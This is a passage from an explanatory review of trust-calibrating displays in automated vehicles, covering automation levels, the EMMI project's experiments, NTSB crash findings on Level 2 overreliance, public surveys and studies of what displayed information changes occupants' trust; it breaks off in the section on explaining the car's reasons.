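# Trust-calibrating displays in automated vehicles: whose trust to influence, with what information, and how far to adapt to the individual

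## What is a trust-calibrating display, and what is unsettled about it?

A trust-calibrating display in an automated vehicle is meant to match the occupants' trust to what the vehicle can do. It usually shows part of what the vehicle has detected around it and what the vehicle is about to do. Calibration can mean raising or lowering trust, depending on the person and the vehicle.

A ride in a Waymo driverless taxi shows roughly what a trust-calibrating display is. Built In's *Why Waymo Is Pouring Money Into Its Driverless Car UX Design* follows Edward Niedermeyer, a longtime car writer, on one such trip. A live support agent greeted him, he watched a safety video and pressed a button, and the steering wheel started turning with nobody behind it. A screen in front of his seat showed an animation of the street, with the cars, traffic lights and pedestrians the car was detecting. A passenger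 can compare this animation with the view through the window. If a cyclist outside also appears on the screen, the car has presumably detected the cyclist. If the cyclist is missing from the screen, the passenger has reason to worry but can do little except have the car pull over.

The screen shows a selective picture of the car's surroundings. In an account from before April 2022, Google Design explains that the route appears in teal, other vehicles as flat blue rectangles, and pedestrians under white spotlights. The designers dimmed the buildings so that they would not compete with the road users for attention. They chose plain rectangles because they feared that an earlier way of drawing vehicles would make riders doubt how well the technology understood its surroundings, and they drew pedestrians, cyclists and even traffic cones realistically to reassure riders. Reassurance is a sensible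 aim for a nervous passenger in a car that drives well, but it is narrower than calibration, because a display built only to reassure cannot lower trust that is already too high.

### What the person in the seat has to do

How much excessive trust matters depends on what the human still has to do. The standard classification of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere a human could drive). *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) explains the levels by the user's role. Three levels matter most here.

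At Level 2 the car both steers and controls its speed, for instance by combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The human is still formally the driver and must watch the road throughout and correct the car's mistakes. At Level 3 the human may stop watching, as with a system that drives by itself in traffic jams, but must take over within a reasonable time when the system signals that they must. At Level 4 the car needs no human within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city.

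Walker and colleagues argue that the dangerous error changes with the level of automation. Too much trust in a Level 2 car can leave nobody watching the road, and investigators have linked fatal crashes to this overtrust. At Level 4 the passenger has nothing to supervise, so the more likely and less serious problem is that people decline to use a car that would have driven them safely.

Waymo's service is at Level 4, and its recent material describes the same kind of screen that Niedermeyer saw. In a slide deck for local officials, Waymo (2024) invites riders to follow the route and "what the Waymo Driver [the automated system] sees". According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, a help page online in March 2026, riders can change the destination, have the car pull over, or cancel during the trip. By August 2026, according to Waymo's answers to riders, the fleet consisted of Jaguar I-PACEs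 and the newer Ojai, and riders could take any seat except the driver's. That month Android Authority (2026) reported that the Ojai was getting a three-screen interface with a "Zen Mode", along with Google's Gemini assistant, which can tell passengers about a building on the route or pull the car over at their request.

Displays in driver-assistance cars follow a similar pattern. Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, observed that most systems then in use showed the surroundings, the planned path and the obstacles detected, citing examples from Google and Tesla. So the driver of a Level 2 car, who must keep deciding whether to step in, has been seeing a display rather similar to the one shown to a robotaxi passenger, who cannot step in.

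### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Most work on automated vehicles has adopted this definition.

Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the automation engaged or looking away from the road. Lee and See distinguish it from trust by describing a chain in which beliefs about the automation shape an attitude, which is trust. That attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour, such as reliance, if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A driver may trust the lane centring but leave it off because it isn't worth the trouble for a two-minute trip. Another may have doubts about it but use it anyway because she is tired.

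*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and notes that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance. A 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, described in the review, suggests why this difference matters to display designers. Information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

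Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the automation's capability along one axis and the person's trust along the other. On the diagonal the two agree. Above the diagonal lies overtrust, where trust exceeds capability; below it lies undertrust, where trust falls short. (Lee and See call the shortfall distrust. Some researchers, including those behind the project described below, measure distrust separately, as an expectation of coming to harm, so undertrust is the safer word.)

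Lee and See use the same graph to define resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a car drives well in sunshine and poorly in fog, and its owner trusts it equally in both. Her trust might be right on average and still be wrong nearly all the time. A good display could raise her trust in sunshine and lower it in fog without changing the average, so a study that measured only average trust would show no effect. A related idea, specificity, is whether she trusts particular functions to different degrees, such as the braking more than the lane changes, and whether her trust changes from one moment to the next as the car's abilities do.

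Trust also has layers, which differ in when they form and how easily anything inside the car can reach them. Walker and colleagues, adapting an earlier model by Hoff and Bashir, distinguish four:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It is a fairly stable trait, and it varies with age, culture and personality among other things.
- Initial trust is what the person brings to a particular vehicle before using it for the first time, built from that disposition and from news reports, friends and the owner's manual.
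- Situational trust belongs to one moment, such as an overtaking manoeuvre in the rain.
- Learned trust grows out of many such moments, as the person sees what the vehicle does and revises their idea of it.

A display works during the ride, so it influences situational trust and, through that, learned trust. By then, the user's disposition to trust and first expectations have already formed.

Learned trust can grow without becoming more accurate. Walker and colleagues recount a road study in which 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the relevant part of the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after about the fifth. Limitations that the manual had described but the drivers never met on the road tended to disappear from their mental model of the system. Walker and colleagues therefore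 want researchers to measure experience by the number of different situations encountered rather than by kilometres, since a driver can cover a thousand uneventful kilometres on one motorway and learn very little about how the system handles roadworks.

### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers ask people about it, mostly by questionnaire, or look for its effects. In Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, which is common in driving research, people rate their agreement with statements about the system's reliability and predictability, its developers' intentions and their own readiness to trust machines. An older scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury covers both trust and distrust. Such questionnaires are too long to answer during a manoeuvre such as a lane change, so many researchers also collect a single rating, often from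 1 to 7, at set points in the drive. Walker and colleagues accept single ratings only where there is no alternative, because one item cannot separate the layers of trust and may well reflect comfort or perceived safety.

Behaviour is a second kind of evidence about trust. People who trust the automation more tend to check the road less often and attend more to other tasks, and Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between how often people checked the road and how much trust they reported. Researchers also record whether and when drivers take over control, and some measure heart rate or skin conductance, which rise with stress. All of these measures can change for reasons other than trust. Excitement can raise the pulse, and a driver may take over early out of good judgement about a difficult junction. Gaze is especially hard to interpret in a study of displays, because a new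 display gives people something new to look at.

A higher score on any of these measures is not by itself evidence of better calibration. If a display raises the average rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, that is an improvement where people had underrated the car and a hazard where they had already overrated it. Points on a questionnaire also can't be converted into a car's ability to handle a roundabout, so nobody can tell from the scale that 5 is the correct answer. Researchers can vary the car's capability and see whether trust follows, or check whether people rely on the automation when it works and step in when it doesn't. Walker and colleagues prefer judging calibration case by case to putting a number on it. They give the example of a driver who gets ready to take over because she expects that the system is about to request it. Judging even a single case like this requires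 knowing what the car could do at that moment.

### The EMMI project

The questions that organise this subject come from a German research project called EMMI, short for empathic human-machine interaction. It ran from September 2020 to December 2023 with federal funding and joined RWTH Aachen University's Institute for Automotive Engineering with the research centre DFKI and four companies. In their project paper, Oetermann and colleagues noted that developers were already showing occupants the surroundings, the planned path and the obstacles, on the theory that understanding builds trust. They considered three matters still open:

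1. Which information has the most influence on users' trust?
2. Does that information benefit a broad population equally?
3. How far should the display take differences between individual users into account?

They worried that too much information, or the wrong kind, could confuse people and so reduce their trust. They called for systematic study of the type, density and timing of information, and of who receives it.

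The project set out to build three subsystems. The first was a speaking avatar meant to respond to the occupant's emotions. DFKI's *EmmI (BMWI Project, 2020-2023)* describes a plan to give the avatar behaviours that increase trust between humans, such as social mimicry. Such behaviours could raise trust however well or badly the car drives, so they are an odd tool for calibration. The second was a display of the vehicle's state and surroundings that changed with the traffic situation. The third, indirect vehicle guidance, let the occupant make requests, such as a lane change or a larger gap to the car ahead, which the automation would carry out only if it was safe. This idea drew on earlier findings that people trust automation more when they can overrule it, even if they never do.

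The aim was somewhat ambiguous from the start. Oetermann and colleagues wrote of regulating trust "to an appropriate level", but in the heading over their plans for the avatar they promised to increase it.

RWTH Aachen University's *EMMI* (2024), the final report on the institute's share of the work, contains two substantial experiments. In the first, in the summer of 2023, 60 participants with usable data rode about 32 kilometres on city streets, country roads and a motorway in and around Aachen. A "safety driver" sitting beside them, behind a partition, steered the car with a joystick. Participants were led to believe that the car was driving itself, and only two suspected that it wasn't. Trust was much higher after the ride than before it, and distrust was lower. When asked what would have reduced their distrust further, nine people named an unobstructed view of the traffic, seven a navigation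 or route display, six some way of influencing the car, and six feedback on what the sensors were detecting.

Those answers suggest that people want a display, but the rise in trust is harder to interpret. The route and the order of situations were the same for everyone, the hidden driver drove defensively, and his calm presence may have been reassuring, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants were also reporting trust in an automated system that did not exist, so their ratings, even if sincere, had no machine capability to match.

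The second experiment tested the finished concepts in a moving driving simulator in November and December 2023. Twenty-eight people, aged 18 to 66, each took four automated motorway drives in random order, one with no aid and the others with the display, requests through the steering wheel or requests through a joystick. The display was a strip at the edge of the windscreen. It showed the speed, the speed limit and the state of the automation on the left, and beside them a three-dimensional view of the road with the vehicles the car had detected, its planned path and the vehicle it was adjusting its speed to. Each drive included situations the team expected to strain trust: roadworks, a lorry to overtake, a car cutting in sharply, a tailgater and a motorway exit. Participants rated their trust and distrust after each situation and filled in longer questionnaires after each drive.

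Trust, distrust, perceived safety, the intention to use such a car and every dimension of user experience did not differ significantly between the drive with the display and the drive without it. The steering-wheel and joystick requests made no significant difference to these measures either, although participants felt more able to influence the drive. Yet almost all of them said they would use the display, and they credited it with increasing their trust and sense of safety. This mismatch between what people said about the display and how they rated their trust with and without it is a reason for caution about any study that relies on asking people whether a display helps.

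Helff (2024) reports in *Empathische Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion zur Erhöhung der Akzeptanz des Automatisierten Fahrens* that the partners tested the avatar separately from this comparison, first in an online study and then on a test bench where participants watched videos of real drives. Both tests used scenes in which pedestrians on opposite sides of a street notice each other and one may be about to cross.

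According to the official abstract of the Aachen report, also entitled *EMMI*, the concepts influenced trust but not significantly, trust was already very high without them, and the simulated automation made no errors. The abstract also says the concepts improved the user experience, but the statistics in the report do not support this. Nor does a non-significant result establish that the concepts influenced trust. The experiment failed to detect an effect, but there may still have been one, because the experiment was poorly suited to detecting it. With 28 people, a simple comparison of two drives has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least roughly half a standard deviation. In addition, a person who already answers 6 on a seven-point scale can go up by only one point.

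The faultless automation is the more serious problem, because a larger sample would not have fixed it. Every drive sat at the top of the capability axis on Lee and See's graph, where overtrust is impossible. Any rise in trust would have counted as better calibration and any fall as worse, so the experiment could not distinguish a display that informs people from one that merely reassures them. It also could not measure resolution, because there were no changes in capability for trust to follow. The team suggested studying imperfect automation in future research. Other groups have run such tests, and their results look quite different.

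Even a clear rise in trust would have left the project's three questions largely as open as they were in 2022. Participants saw the detected vehicles, the planned path and the speed information together or not at all, so the comparison could not have shown which of these mattered. The analysis used averages over a group too small to divide reliably by age, experience or disposition, and an average can hide the fact that a display helps some people and unsettles others. The display also adapted only to the traffic, so everyone who drove past the same roadworks saw the same picture.

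## Whose trust should the display try to change?

The EMMI team compared average trust with and without the display, but averages do not show who trusted the car too much, too little or about the right amount. Whose trust the display should try to change depends largely on what the person in the seat has to do. At Level 2, the strongest case is for lowering the trust of drivers who have stopped watching the road. At Level 4, it is for raising the trust of passengers who are afraid of a car that drives well, while at Level 3 both too much and too little trust matter.

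| Role | Cost of trusting too much | Cost of trusting too little |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver, Level 2 | Nobody is watching when the car makes a mistake | The driver leaves the system off or overrides it needlessly |
| Standby driver, Level 3 | The driver is asleep or out of reach when the car asks for a takeover | The driver watches the road throughout and gains little from the automation |
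| Passenger, Level 4 | The passenger is slow to call for help or stop the ride when something goes wrong | The passenger refuses to ride, or rides in fear |

### The driver who has to supervise

Overtrust in Level 2 automation can kill people who never chose to rely on it. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes two crashes that killed three people, all drivers of other vehicles. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at night and at highway speed. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. The NTSB, the US government's accident investigator, found overreliance in both cases, by which it means using automation without properly monitoring it or in situations it wasn't designed for.

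In the San Antonio crash of February 2024, the driver hit a stopped car that the driver ahead of him had swerved around. He had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. The driver-monitoring system alerted him twice for looking away too long, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for about one second, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. Ford had designed the system so that even a brief glance at the road reset the alert timer.

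The Philadelphia crash, eight days later, is harder to interpret. The driver's estimated blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal limit, and she was driving at 72 mph (116 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. She was probably holding a phone in her line of sight, which the monitoring camera recorded as attention to the road. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the phone use to overreliance on the automation. But investigators never interviewed her, and a drunk driver might well have picked up the phone in a car without automation.

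Crashes like these show the harm overreliance can cause but not how common it is. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is the best summary of the evidence on that question. It pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants comparing Level 2 with manual driving. With the automation on, drivers looked at the road less and elsewhere more, by about half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium-sized effect.

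The evidence on side tasks, such as texting, is weaker. Vasta and Biondi found an overall increase of 0.28 standard deviations, but most of it came from three simulator samples, where the increase was 0.76. In seven samples on real roads, it was 0.11 and not statistically significant. The side-task results, unlike the gaze results, also showed signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

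Experienced drivers may be more of a concern than novices. In two of the road studies in the meta-analysis, with 32 and 23 drivers, it was the drivers already experienced with Level 2 who gave more attention to side tasks when the automation was on. This would fit the cruise-control study in which drivers' trust grew while they forgot the limitations they had never encountered. A display aimed at Level 2 overtrust might therefore matter more in the sixth month of ownership than in the first week.

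None of this measures trust directly. A driver can look away out of boredom without overrating the car, and Vasta and Biondi favour a similar explanation, that underloaded drivers seek stimulation, though this fits poorly with their finding that mental workload was about the same in both modes. If boredom is the main cause, even a display that corrected drivers' trust perfectly would leave many of them looking out of the side window.

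The San Antonio crash raises a similar doubt. According to the NTSB, the driver understood how BlueCruise worked and what its limits were, so reminding him of those limits would have added little. Showing him the detected traffic might not have helped either. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's sensors registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, so a display would presumably not have shown it until then. Only a driver who was comparing the screen with the road would have noticed that the car was missing. For drivers like these, stricter monitoring of where they look may help more than any change in trust, and the NTSB wants national performance standards for such monitoring.

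Still, reducing overtrust in Level 2 systems seems a higher priority than reducing undertrust, because drivers who distrust these systems and leave the lane centring off seem to lose some convenience but no safety. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited by the NTSB, found that Nissan and BMW models equipped with Level 2 did not crash less often than similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The models dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better.

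Many people in the industry share the worry about misuse. *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (Li Fusheng, 2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 mobility professionals in ten countries by Economist Enterprise, supported by the brake maker Brembo. Of those surveyed, 30% named the misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of road safety problems, and two-thirds thought that some carmakers' advertising overstated what the systems can do. Another 24% named distraction by the growing number of functions inside the car, a problem that adding a display could worsen.

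Product names can raise expectations before a driver has seen any display. Tesla sold its Level 2 system as "Full Self-Driving" and has since added "(Supervised)" to the name. Experts and regulators had called the original name misleading because drivers must always watch the road, Newsday reported in March 2026. The road safety regulator NHTSA has upgraded its investigation of how the system copes with poor visibility, which covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. The investigation concerns what the car can detect, not what its drivers believed, but it identifies conditions, such as fog and sun glare, in which a driver's trust may need to fall quickly.

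### The driver on standby

A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so looking away is no longer a sign of overtrust. The dangerous belief at Level 3 is that the car will always request a takeover early enough, whatever the driver is doing. Undertrust is safer, but a driver who watches the road constantly loses the benefit of Level 3 over Level 2.

Letting drivers do other things also makes it harder for them to learn what the car can do, because side tasks, as Walker and colleagues point out, may keep them from observing the system's behaviour. Someone who has answered e-mail through twenty traffic jams knows that nothing went wrong, but not how close the car came to its limits. Walker and colleagues also want theories of trust to include people's belief that they can regain control when they need to. At Level 3 this belief can be wrong even when the driver judges the car correctly, for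 example if she overestimates how fast she can put down a laptop and work out what is happening ahead.

There is too little evidence to say with much confidence which error is more common. Vasta and Biondi left Level 3 out of their analysis partly because they had found only one experiment on real roads that compared it with manual driving. The error to prioritise may also change during a trip. In a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, a driver who picks up her phone on a suitable stretch of motorway has done nothing wrong. If the car then drops back to Level 2 and she keeps reading, the same level of trust is now excessive. Designers therefore have good reason to focus a Level 3 display on what the driver must do now and how soon that could change.

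### The passenger with nothing to supervise

The case for putting undertrust first is strongest at Level 4, and many people are nervous about driverless cars. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). In a YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis. Britons were also the most wary in YouGov's eight-country study of self-driving transport (2026), with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

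Some people probably lose more than others by avoiding automated vehicles. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled as Safety Concerns and Trust Gaps Persist* (2026), a survey of 2,898 US vehicle owners, respondents expected automated vehicles to be valuable in retirement more often than at any other stage of life. But Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, which surveyed 8,567 US adults in early 2026, found that only 1.1% of those aged 65 and over had ridden in one, compared with 12.8% of those aged 25 to 44.

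Fear of a driverless car is undertrust only if the car deserves more trust, and the surveys can't establish that. They measured comfort, trust or enthusiasm in general and did not compare the answers with the record of any particular vehicle. Trust also depends on the stakes. JD Power found that 54% of people had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% to transport children. The car may drive equally well on both errands, but a parent who demands stronger evidence for the second does so because more could be lost. It would be odd to count that as an error for a display to correct.

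Time does not seem to be settling the matter by itself. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers came to trust Level 2 more over those years, while their comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined. That is roughly the opposite of what the risks would recommend, although some of the extra trust in Level 2 may reflect better systems. More recent movements are small or mixed:

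- The share of US drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13% in a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, as Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. The sample was 888 people, according to Kelley Blue Book, so a change of this size could be chance, and the figure had been 15% in 2022.
- The share of Americans enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars rose from 25% in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) to 32% in the same pollster's *Driverless Cars* (2026).
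- JD Power's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles stood at 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026.

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, nearly 72% of past riders would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. In Pew's survey, 40% of past riders were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5%. A single survey cannot show how much of this difference the ride caused, because the people who ride first are more often male, younger, richer and more educated, and many of them presumably got in because they already trusted the car.

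Most people who distrust driverless cars have never ridden in one. By Batur and Pendyala's figures, about 73 of every 100 American adults have never ridden in an automated vehicle and did not say they would be comfortable alone in one. Only about 2 in 100 have ridden in one and still did not say they would be comfortable alone. Living near a service does not change this much. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used one. A display inside the car can't influence people who won't get in, but it can help anxious first-time riders and people who rode once and did not enjoy it. Both groups are small, though they will grow if the services do.

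### Two users and two displays

Average trust is a poor guide to whether a display has helped the right people. Suppose a car's capability is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and two people use it, one trusting it at 50 and the other at 90. Each is 20 points from the correct value, so the mean absolute error, the average distance between trust and capability regardless of direction, is 20. Display A adds 10 points to each person's trust, while Display B moves each person's trust halfway towards 70.

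| | Low-trust user | High-trust user | Mean trust | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| With display A | 60 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| With display B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 10 |

A reduced one person's error by exactly as much as it increased the other's, while B halved the error for both. But a study that compared average trust would report that A worked and B had no effect.

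If A added 15 points, the high-trust user would reach 100, the top of the scale, and the mean error would fall to 17.5. This modest apparent improvement in calibration would come entirely from the scale's upper limit. Without that limit, the user would have reached 105 and the mean error would still be 20.

The plain average also treats overtrust and undertrust as equally bad, which they are not at Level 2. If each point of overtrust counts three times as much as a point of undertrust, the weighted error before any display is (20 + 3 × 20) / 2 = 40. Display A raises it to 50 and display B lowers it to 20. If a designer can correct only one of the two users, bringing either to exactly 70 cuts the plain error to 10. The weighted error falls to 10 if the designer corrects the high-trust user, but only to 30 if the designer corrects the low-trust user. For a Level 4 passenger, the designer might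 reverse the weights and correct the low-trust user instead. Whose trust to change therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is for a person in that role.

The example has a serious limit because trust and capability share no natural scale. A questionnaire score of 70 does not correspond to a car that handles 70% of junctions. A shared scale can even suggest the wrong behaviour. A car that completes 99 of 100 journeys without a mistake might score 99, but at Level 2 its driver still has to watch the road on every journey, because she doesn't know on which one it will make a mistake.

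So researchers can't fill in the table with real measurements. They can still look for its pattern by grouping people by their initial trust and checking whether trust rises among those who started too low and falls among those who started too high. But they need some independent reason to think the first group's trust was too low, such as people taking over when the car was handling the situation well.

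### Acceptance as the goal

Many people who work on trust in automated vehicles want the public to accept the technology, so they try to increase trust rather than calibrate it. The title of Helff's paper on EMMI promises increased acceptance, and Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust regardless of what the technology can do. Public acceptance is a reasonable goal. A company cannot run a service that nobody will use, and if driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, people will die each year because of needless reluctance to use them.

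JD Power's index illustrates the difference between increasing acceptance and making trust accurate. It combines people's comfort with self-driving vehicles in several settings and their intention to buy one. Someone who wants a driverless car because he wrongly believes it can handle a blizzard raises the score as much as someone who wants one after studying its record. Between 2024 and 2026 the index did not change, and JD Power describes confidence as stalled. Over the same period, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so there was some progress in understanding the technology, which accurate trust partly depends on.

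Raising low trust in a reliable Level 4 car is calibration, which is a good defence of a reassuring robotaxi display against the charge that firms are merely selling their product. If the capability in the example were 95 instead of 70, both users' trust would be below it, and a designer who cared only about accuracy would want to raise both. A design that would be reckless at Level 2 may therefore be right for a passenger who has nothing to supervise.

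The defence holds only while the rider's trust is below what the car deserves. Walker and colleagues grant that a system that never failed should always be trusted, but they consider complete reliability unachievable in anything so complex, so even at Level 4 some degree of trust is too much. A robotaxi that is unsure about a flooded street, or has stopped somewhere awkward, deserves less trust than it did a minute earlier, and a designer who seeks acceptance has a motive to hide this. The means matter as well. Like the mimicry planned for EMMI's avatar, a soothing voice would work equally well in a car that had missed a cyclist. (Whether a company may use the voice anyway is partly a legal and ethical question.)

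Acceptance can also stay low when trust is accurate. In YouGov's British poll, 85% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience. Many of them distrust the car, but some may like having a person there to help with the luggage, or want drivers to keep their jobs. A display has no error to correct in someone who believes the car drives well but would still rather not take it.

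## Which information changes trust most?

No single kind of information raises trust most in every experiment. Explaining why the car is doing something raises trust most consistently, but the gains are small and sometimes disappear. Showing the car's planned path raised trust in one large experiment and lowered it in another led by the same researcher. Most of these experiments are also better evidence of how much information changes trust than of whether it makes trust more accurate.

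Suppose a Level 4 car slows down on a city street because a woman is walking towards the kerb. Its display could give the passenger five kinds of information:

| Content | What the passenger sees or hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| System status | "Automated driving on, 30 km/h" | Whether the car is driving itself, and how fast |
| Detected objects | An outline around the woman | The car has noticed her |
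| Predicted movements | A symbol above her head | The car expects her to cross |
| Planned path | A line on the road that stops short of her | What the car will do next |
| Reason | "Slowing for a pedestrian" | Why the car is slowing |

Detecting, predicting and planning are also successive stages in the car's processing. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) built their experiment around these stages in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*. Each stage depends on the one before, so information about them overlaps. A passenger who sees the planned path stop short of the woman can work out that the car has detected her, even if the screen doesn't mark her.

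### System status

Nearly every car already shows its speed and whether the automation is on. Researchers therefore tend to treat this status information as the baseline and study what other information adds to it, so the effect of status information itself remains largely unmeasured.

The automation's status may still be the most important information on the screen for a driver whose car has just dropped from Level 3 to Level 2. If seeing it makes her look up at the road, her reliance on the car has changed, which a trust questionnaire could fail to detect.

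### Detected objects

Displaying detected objects seems to build more trust when people can check them against the view outside. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, describe a 2022 study by Woide and colleagues in which a bird's-eye view of detected vehicles built trust only when people could verify it against the real traffic.

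In *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, Häuslschmid and colleagues (2017) overlaid three displays on a driving scene: a miniature model of the surroundings, a human-like chauffeur, and the car's ordinary indicators as a baseline. The miniature model raised trust the most. But it showed the car's actions as well as its interpretation of the situation, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the display of detected objects.

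When researchers tested the display of detected objects on its own, trust often did not change. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, with 32 and 41 participants, in which coloured overlays marked the road users that image-recognition software had found. Participants reported better situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what was around them and what might happen next, with little added mental effort, but their trust did not rise. In the larger 2022 experiment, described below, marking detected objects had no significant overall effect on trust either.

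Evidence from real roads is more favourable. In *What and When to Explain*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations with passengers in moving vehicles. Showing what the vehicle perceived improved trust and situation awareness without adding to mental workload, even when the display gave no reason for the vehicle's actions. People may need more reassurance on a real ride than when watching a video at home, where failing to detect a cyclist can't hurt anyone.

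Flohr, Valiyaveettil and colleagues (2023), in *Prototyping Autonomous Vehicle Windshields with AR and Real-Time Object Detection Visualization*, also displayed detected objects during real driving. They combined live object detection with a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a human stands in for the automation. This makes the display realistic but complicates any claim about calibration, because the software may miss a parked bicycle that the human driver easily avoids. A passenger's trust in "the car" then has to match two different abilities, the software's detection and the human's driving.

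### Predicted movements and the planned path

Colley's group tested both kinds of information in 2022 and again a year later, with conflicting results. In each experiment, people watched a video of a real drive from inside the car and imagined that the car was driving itself. Afterwards, they rated their trust by scoring from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements: that they trusted the system and that they could rely on it.

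The 2022 experiment had 216 participants in eight groups, covering every combination of detected objects, predicted movements and planned path. The predictions appeared as coloured circles above pedestrians, showing whether they were predicted to cross, and as arrows ahead of other vehicles. The second experiment, reported in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023), had 238 participants in four groups and did not mark pedestrians.

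| | 2022 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting of the video | Busy inner city | Calm town |
| How the planned path was made | Arrows drawn by hand | Line computed by planning software |
| Mean trust without the planned path | 3.54 | 3.41 |
| Mean trust with the planned path | 3.11 | 3.71 |
| Mental workload without and with predictions, out of 20 | 9.89 and 12.40 | No significant difference |

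Showing the planned path lowered trust by about 0.43 standard deviations in the 2022 experiment and raised it by about 0.31 in the 2023 experiment. The p-values were 0.001 and 0.004. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the path had no effect.) Both experiments tested many outcomes, so an occasional false positive is likely, but chance is unlikely to have produced two results this strong in opposite directions.

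The settings may explain part of the conflict. In a calm town, a line along the road shows the passenger where the car is going and covers little else, but in a crowded street it competes for attention with pedestrians, parked cars and, for half the participants in 2022, a set of circles and arrows. The paths were also drawn differently, which could have affected how convincing each looked, regardless of the information it showed.

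Colley and colleagues interpreted the 2022 result as a sign of overtrust. In their view, people who saw no display trusted a car they knew little about, and those who saw its uncertain, flickering perception became more realistic. This is possible, but the experiment can't establish it because nobody measured how much trust the car deserved. By the same reasoning, the rise in trust in 2023 would look harmful.

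Showing predicted movements did not significantly change trust in either experiment. In the 2022 experiment, however, it raised ratings of visual clutter from 2.53 to 4.16 and lowered people's belief that the car recognised every pedestrian from 5.65 to 4.51, both on seven-point scales. The researchers suggest that participants were comparing the car's guess about each pedestrian with their own, which takes effort and exposes the car's wrong guesses. An earlier virtual-reality study by Colley's group found that showing pedestrians' intentions raised trust, so the problem may be the number of predictions on screen or the way they looked, rather than predictions as such.

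The 2023 paper's abstract credits predicted paths with improving perceived safety. The results section, however, reports no significant difference in perceived safety.

Both experiments also give reason for caution about asking people to judge a car's driving. Everyone within an experiment watched the same drive, but the display changed how people rated the steering, even though it gave them no new evidence about it. People who saw predictions rated the steering lower in 2022 (5.64 against 5.99 on a seven-point scale) but higher in 2023 (5.93 against 5.51). A human had done the steering in the 2023 video. Perhaps a generally good or bad impression influenced all of people's ratings.

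Other work supports showing the planned path. According to Colley and colleagues, von Sawitzky and colleagues found that showing the car's own manoeuvre or path significantly increased trust. In a driving-simulator study with 18 people, Müller, Colley and colleagues (2022, *AR4CAD*) found that trust depended heavily on seeing the car's driving decisions and information about road users, and less on information about the location. However, in a preliminary experiment with 280 people in the 2023 paper, none of twelve ways of drawing paths produced significantly different trust from showing no paths. Each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

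### Reasons for what the car does

A planned path shows that the car will stop, while a reason connects the stop to something in the world. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as understandable information presented as all or part of the reason for an outcome, in text, speech or pictures.

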